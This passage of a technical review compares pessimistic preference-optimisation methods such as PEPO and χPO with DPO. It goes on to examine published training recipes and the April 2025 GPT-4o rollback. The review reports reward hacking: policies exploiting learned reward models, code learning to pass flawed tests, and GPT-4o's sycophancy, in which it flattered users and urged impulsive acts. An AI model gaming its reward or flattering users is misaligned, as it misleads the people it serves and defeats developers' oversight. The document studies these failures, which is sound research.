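2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss.
3. At generation time, give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, then rescale the weights to add up to one.

The exact rule also corrects each policy's weights by a factor that depends on the prompt. The following example leaves that factor out.

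| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Policy 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Lowest | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| After rescaling | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Only policy 2 thinks highly of C. A plain average would give C 20% of the time, and PEPO gives it 9%.

Adding up the weights of every possible text is infeasible, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. They draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the response's lowest weight divided by the probability that policy assigns to it. In the example, they would accept 55% of draws. They can accept far fewer long responses, because if the policies overlap by 95% at each token, their overlap over 100 tokens can be as low as 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%. They therefore also tested a faster version that takes the lowest probability separately at each token,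 and used it for most of the large experiments.

The proof covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and response is treated separately and data about one reveals nothing about another. It requires good coverage only of the policy we compare against, and the developer need not know how the responses were sampled. But the bound on the number of comparisons grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it far too large for language.

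The proof also requires the number of policies, L, to be at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ), where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. Even one prompt with four responses would need 21 policies at δ = 0.05, but the language-model experiments used two to four. The proof also requires a varying correction to the DPO loss, and the experiments used a constant instead. They therefore test a method that was inspired by the theorem but is not covered by its guarantee.

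Training on separate subsets does not always make the policies disagree where data are missing. In the four-response example, only one subset can contain the single comparison about invented citations. The other policies are trained without it and stay at the reference policy's rate of invented citations, which we take to be 50%. With β = 1, if the label is wrong, plain DPO raises the rate to 80%, and by our calculation PEPO raises it to 71%. If the label is right, DPO lowers the rate to 19% and PEPO only to 27%. PEPO changes the rate less in both cases, and because the label is right 73% of the time, its average rate is higher, at about 39% compared with 35% for DPO.

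### Results with 7- to 34-billion-parameter models

Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on Zephyr, Mistral, Llama and Yi models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare each trained model's answers with the initial model's on the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. On every base model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. PEPO's rose and then levelled off, as long as L was large enough. For two models, the table compares PEPO with the two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch.

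| Initial model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads χPO by about five points on both models, roughly 2.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. Each setting used one random seed, so the standard errors cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

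Increasing the number of policies, L, beyond two lowered the win rate on Zephyr and Mistral, because each policy then learned from less data. In a small artificial problem with 20 possible answers, L = 3 worked best and larger values slowed learning.

Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead over χPO to the mismatch between the reference policy and the sources of the UltraFeedback responses. They tested this explanation on an artificial problem with three options, but did not report a language-model run with comparisons sampled from the reference policy. Such a run would show whether PEPO still leads when χPO's assumption holds.

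Another result suggests that less pessimism may be better. The exact rejection sampler was very slow, so the team also tried weights equal to the average probability minus η standard deviations. Their theory requires η = √(L − 1), which is 1.4 for three policies, but a value such as 0.1 worked better. On Llama, this variant had a higher win rate than DPO and token-by-token PEPO. At η = 0.1 it is close to a plain average, so part of PEPO's gain may come from combining several policies. Setting η to zero in the same experiment would measure that part.

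### Cost and tuning

The methods differ in where they add work. The table covers settings beyond those that DPO or ordinary RLHF already needs.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work in generation | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Train and run every member | None | Number of members, combination rule, λ |
| χPO | Almost none | None | Clipping limit |
| DPO+SFT | Small | None | Weight of the supervised term, responses to imitate |
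| PEPO, token by token | Little in total | Run L policies for each token | L, correction to the loss |
| PEPO, rejection sampling | Little in total | Run L policies, often on many rejected drafts | L, correction to the loss, limit on attempts |

Some ensembles use fewer computing resources by sharing a frozen network and training only a separate output layer for each member. Similarly, PEPO's policies share one frozen model, and each adds trained weights equal to about 0.5–1.5% of the model's parameter count.

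Splitting the data also keeps PEPO's total training compute close to that of a single DPO run. For the Llama model, Barla and colleagues report 3.61 hours per epoch for one policy on one GPU, and 0.90 hours for four policies trained at the same time on four GPUs. Generation is more of a problem, because exact rejection sampling is slow. Producing and judging the AlpacaEval answers this way took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with about 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version. As training went on, the policies agreed less and the sampler often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. PEPO also doesn't produce a single model that could be trained further, so it suits only the last stage of a pipeline.

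Neither of the two comparisons with published numbers is fair to the baselines. Barla and colleagues tried three values of L for PEPO but only one set of parameters each for χPO and DPO+SFT. They set β = 0.1 for every method, although the same β does not produce equally cautious policies across methods. The supervised term in DPO+SFT had a weight of 0.005, and a different weight might have changed that method's result considerably. They also chose each method's best epoch on the same prompts they used to report win rates, which probably makes all the win rates somewhat too high.

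Early stopping is the obvious alternative to pessimism. Barla and colleagues show that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss selects a poor checkpoint, since higher validation losses went with better win rates. They conclude that early stopping is not an option because a developer cannot monitor the quality of generated answers during training. But they measured that quality after every epoch, which took about half an hour each time on their faster GPU. A developer could do the same on a separate set of prompts and keep the best checkpoint. This would take far less time than 80 hours of rejection sampling, but the language-model judge might share biases with the preference data.

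The summarisation experiments support the same conclusion. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, although with high variance, and then declined. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the decline. In Wang, Du and colleagues' runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the gold score stayed close to its peak, so a pessimistic method would have had little decline to prevent.

A stronger test would tune β and the stopping point for every method on one set of prompts, report results on another, and repeat each run with several seeds. It would also compare methods at equal KL divergence. Until someone runs this test, the evidence mainly supports using pessimistic methods to limit the damage from a badly chosen β or too many epochs. This is still useful to developers who can't search carefully for good settings.

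### What is lost when good responses are rare

A method that penalises rare responses also penalises good responses that are rare. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem in 0.01% of attempts, and the reward model correctly assigns a reward of 1 to the solution and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty would give the solution 69% of the time, while the best policy under χPO's penalty would give it about 0.09% of the time.

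The same numbers apply if the response is worthless and the reward model overrates it. χPO cannot distinguish the two cases, so it limits both responses, and here that prevents a disaster. The developer can choose a smaller β, but this also relaxes the limit on overrated responses. Tests have already shown excess caution. When the reward model was accurate, InferenceTimePessimism, the pessimistic alternative to best-of-N sampling, reduced the gain on mathematics questions by a sixth.

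A pessimistic method can also penalise a response that the data cover well, if it measures coverage by the wrong distribution. Barla and colleagues show this with their three-option problem, in which the second option is the best, with an average reward of 1.5 against 1 for the others. It makes up 93% of the sampled responses in the data, but the reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time. A policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of about 1.1 under the data distribution and 4,000 under the reference policy.

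In their experiment, PEPO found the best option once it had enough data, while χPO stayed with an inferior one. More comparisons would not have fixed this, because we calculate that with the team's setting of β = 0.001, χPO's target policy would give the best option only about 12% of the time even if the fitted rewards were exactly right. A smaller β would help, but to choose one, a developer would need to know that the reference policy was a poor guide to the data. DPO also failed, because it could overrate the other two options, which were rare in the data.

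The loss is larger when the developer can still collect comparisons. Rare responses with high scores are then worth showing to labellers, but a cautious policy would seldom produce them. Huang and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the supervised term in DPO+SFT gives a method that has strong guarantees for online learning and does not need the convexity condition. The reversed term steers the policy away from familiar responses, so labellers judge more responses that the existing data cover poorly.

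## What published training recipes and a reported failure show

The pessimistic methods tested so far come from research papers. Two 2025 technical reports on released models, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe rewards learned from preferences in some detail. Neither describes any explicit pessimism, such as scoring a response by its lowest plausible reward or lowering its score when several reward models disagree. Both teams did much of their reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and DeepSeek used a preference reward for only a few hundred training steps.

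### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a known result or by running code against tests. The score therefore doesn't depend on a reward model fitted to comparisons of other responses. If the check is sound, even a solution that the policy finds once in a million attempts gets the right score the first time it appears.

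Rare responses still cause a problem, because the policy has to produce a solution before the check can reward it. DeepSeek drew 16 responses to each question. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains a solution about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group contains a solution 0.16% of the time.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tracks success on single and repeated attempts during training. Its reward is a task score minus penalties, including one for repeated tool calls. For the model trained on knowledge work, the single-attempt success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from more often producing the kind of solution the starting policy could already find.

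The check can also be wrong. Tests may pass code that fails on other inputs, and a policy trained against them can learn to write such code. Running the same tests on more samples will not reveal this misspecification.

Some developers train on preferences first and task rewards afterwards. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages for an open reasoning model: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on pairs of responses that differ clearly in quality, and RLVR with an algorithm built on GRPO. *Thomson* (2026) also starts reinforcement learning from a DPO checkpoint. It first trains single steps on varied tasks, then whole sequences of planning and tool use. In both recipes, the problem of thin comparison data arises at the DPO stage because DPO is a form of plug-in optimisation.

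Both reports found DPO useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. *Thomson* reports the expected highest reward among k sampled responses, which was higher for the DPO checkpoint at every k tested. This measure uses the training reward, so it could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit an error in that reward.

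An earlier model in the Olmo family kept a much stronger KL penalty than DeepSeek did. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version used GRPO in its RLVR stage with β = 0.1 and no reward model. The penalty can preserve general abilities or keep training stable, but it does not guard against preference scores based on too little data, because that stage uses no preference scores.

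### How DeepSeek limited its preference reward

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. The team also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to keep the reward model from learning to favour long answers.

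Repeated judgements reduce noise but do not widen coverage. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, the only label about invented citations is wrong 27% of the time. Four independent judgements of that pair would give a wrong majority about 6% of the time and a tie about 23% of the time. If a filter drops ties, a tie would leave no data about citations. Four judgements by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because they tend to share that model's biases.

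A separate safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores one response at a time, so its training fixes the absolute level of the reward as well as the differences between responses. It can still incorrectly score a kind of response that the labels didn't cover.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. The team had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and noted that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only with rule-based rewards, trained for 10,400 steps. The final reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because the team found that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

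DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty, setting β to 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage, and kept most settings for the second. This value is far too low for Wu and colleagues' guarantee to offer any assurance.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, which resets the penalty to zero. If training reached the exact optimum each time, each period would multiply every response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). Four periods would then produce the same policy as one period with β/4. The penalty therefore slows the policy's change but doesn't keep it close to the responses that the judge originally compared.

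GRPO further weakens the link between β and the reward because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05 in one group and 1 in another, a response 0.1 above average in the first group gets the same push as a response 2 points above average in the second. Relative to differences in reward, the KL penalty is 20 times weaker in the first group. If 0.1 is less than the reward model's typical error, GRPO amplifies noise that a pessimistic method would discount.

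The Qwen team's recipe similarly separates checked rewards from learned ones. Its reasoning stage used GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task with three types of reward: fixed rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences.

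| | DeepSeek-R1, final stage | Qwen3, general stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference data | DeepSeek-V3's judgements of 66,000 pairs | Human preferences, amount not given |
| Other rewards | Rules for reasoning, format and language; safety model | Rules; scoring against a reference answer |
| Optimiser | GRPO | GRPO named only for the earlier reasoning stage |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 in the first stage, most settings kept | Not given |
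| Stopping rule | 1,700 steps, preference reward in the last 400 | Not given |
| New comparisons during the stage | None described | None described |
| Explicit pessimism | None described | None described |

Six smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four-stage process. The Qwen team trained them to imitate larger Qwen3 models, first by training on the larger models' answers and then by matching the larger models' token probabilities on the smaller models' own answers. The smaller models had no reward model to exploit, but they could inherit any behavior the larger models had learned from one.

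### How routine safeguards do part of pessimism's work

A KL penalty and a limit on training steps both restrict how far the policy moves. This reduces the damage from reward errors but also limits improvements that the data support well.

Short training also gives a protection that the closed-form policy lacks, because the reward model can't directly reinforce a response that the policy never samples, however badly it would overrate that response. At 512 responses per step, DeepSeek's last 400 steps would have used about 205,000 responses, some of them for reasoning tasks without a preference reward. A behaviour that occurs at a constant rate of once in a million responses would have only about a 19% chance of appearing in that sample. But one that occurs once in a thousand responses would appear about 205 times, which may be enough for a wrong score to make it more common. Because responses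 share parameters, training on other responses could also make a rare behaviour more common before it has ever appeared.

Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses addresses sparse data more directly, and refitting the reward model on these labels reduced overoptimisation in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which covers an earlier generation of models, describes adjusting the reward model with human feedback on the Qwen models' responses.

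Using several reward signals can also help, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Combined reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 50% quality, 50% approval | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 30% quality, 70% approval | 0.65 | 0.68 |
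| Lower of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In a weighted average, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β = 0.05, raising the weight on approval from 50% to 70% increases the share of flattering answers from 5% to 65%. Using the lower of the two scores, as the worst-case rule for ensembles does, still ranks the honest answer higher. Each of DeepSeek's general prompts received only a helpfulness reward or a safety reward, so neither reward could limit the other through an average or a minimum.

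Evaluation before release tests the finished policy and can catch an error whatever its cause. Keeping the current model unless tests show that the new one is better resembles pessimistic MLE with the current model as its baseline. This protects only against problems that the tests measure, and the tests can miss rare ones. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, testers who hold 500 conversations have about a 39% chance of seeing the misbehavior.

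### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, for instance by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model went beyond flattery by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

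OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

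The tests before release gave mixed evidence. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

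The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI mainly changed how it decides on releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. On the training side, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI announced no correction for uncertainty in its rewards.

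The incident is a clear case of optimising an imperfect reward. Users' approval is related to an answer's quality, but training favoured answers that won approval in other ways. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

This failure does not test the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, in which the reward model has the right form and fails because a few noisy comparisons decide the ranking. Thumbs ratings judge single responses, and OpenAI does not explain how it turned them into a reward. Its account also does not suggest a shortage of data. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the ratings were of responses that a deployed model had given. If users do reward flattery, a pessimistic method would also end up choosing the flattering answer,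 because its margin of uncertainty would shrink towards zero as ratings accumulated.

Sparse data may still have contributed. Users may seldom rate the conversations in which agreement does the most harm, such as those about a personal crisis. If so, the reward could have been wrong there because it had too few labels. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether this happened.

### What developers leave out

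Developers choose which details to publish. The Qwen report of 2023 gave its reward models' accuracy on several sets of test comparisons, while the description of Qwen3's general stage gives no accuracy figure. If a report gives no KL coefficient, the team may have used no penalty, or may have used one without reporting it.

Technical reports mostly describe models that a company was willing to release, so they leave out most failed runs. DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking is therefore informative, because the team explains why it limited a method it still used. OpenAI published its account after a failure that its users could see. A similar failure caught before release might never have become public, so such reports cannot be used to estimate how often overoptimisation occurs.

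A developer could just as well have left pessimism out of a recipe because training several reward models takes more compute, or because the sampler would be slower, so its absence does not show that the developer tried it and found it unnecessary. None of the reports compares two models that differ only in whether the reward was pessimistic. DeepSeek's 400-step limit may have prevented serious overoptimisation, or 800 steps may have been just as safe for most prompts. The GPT-4o rollback comes closest to a comparison, because the same users had the older model before and after the update. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the rollback cannot isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.
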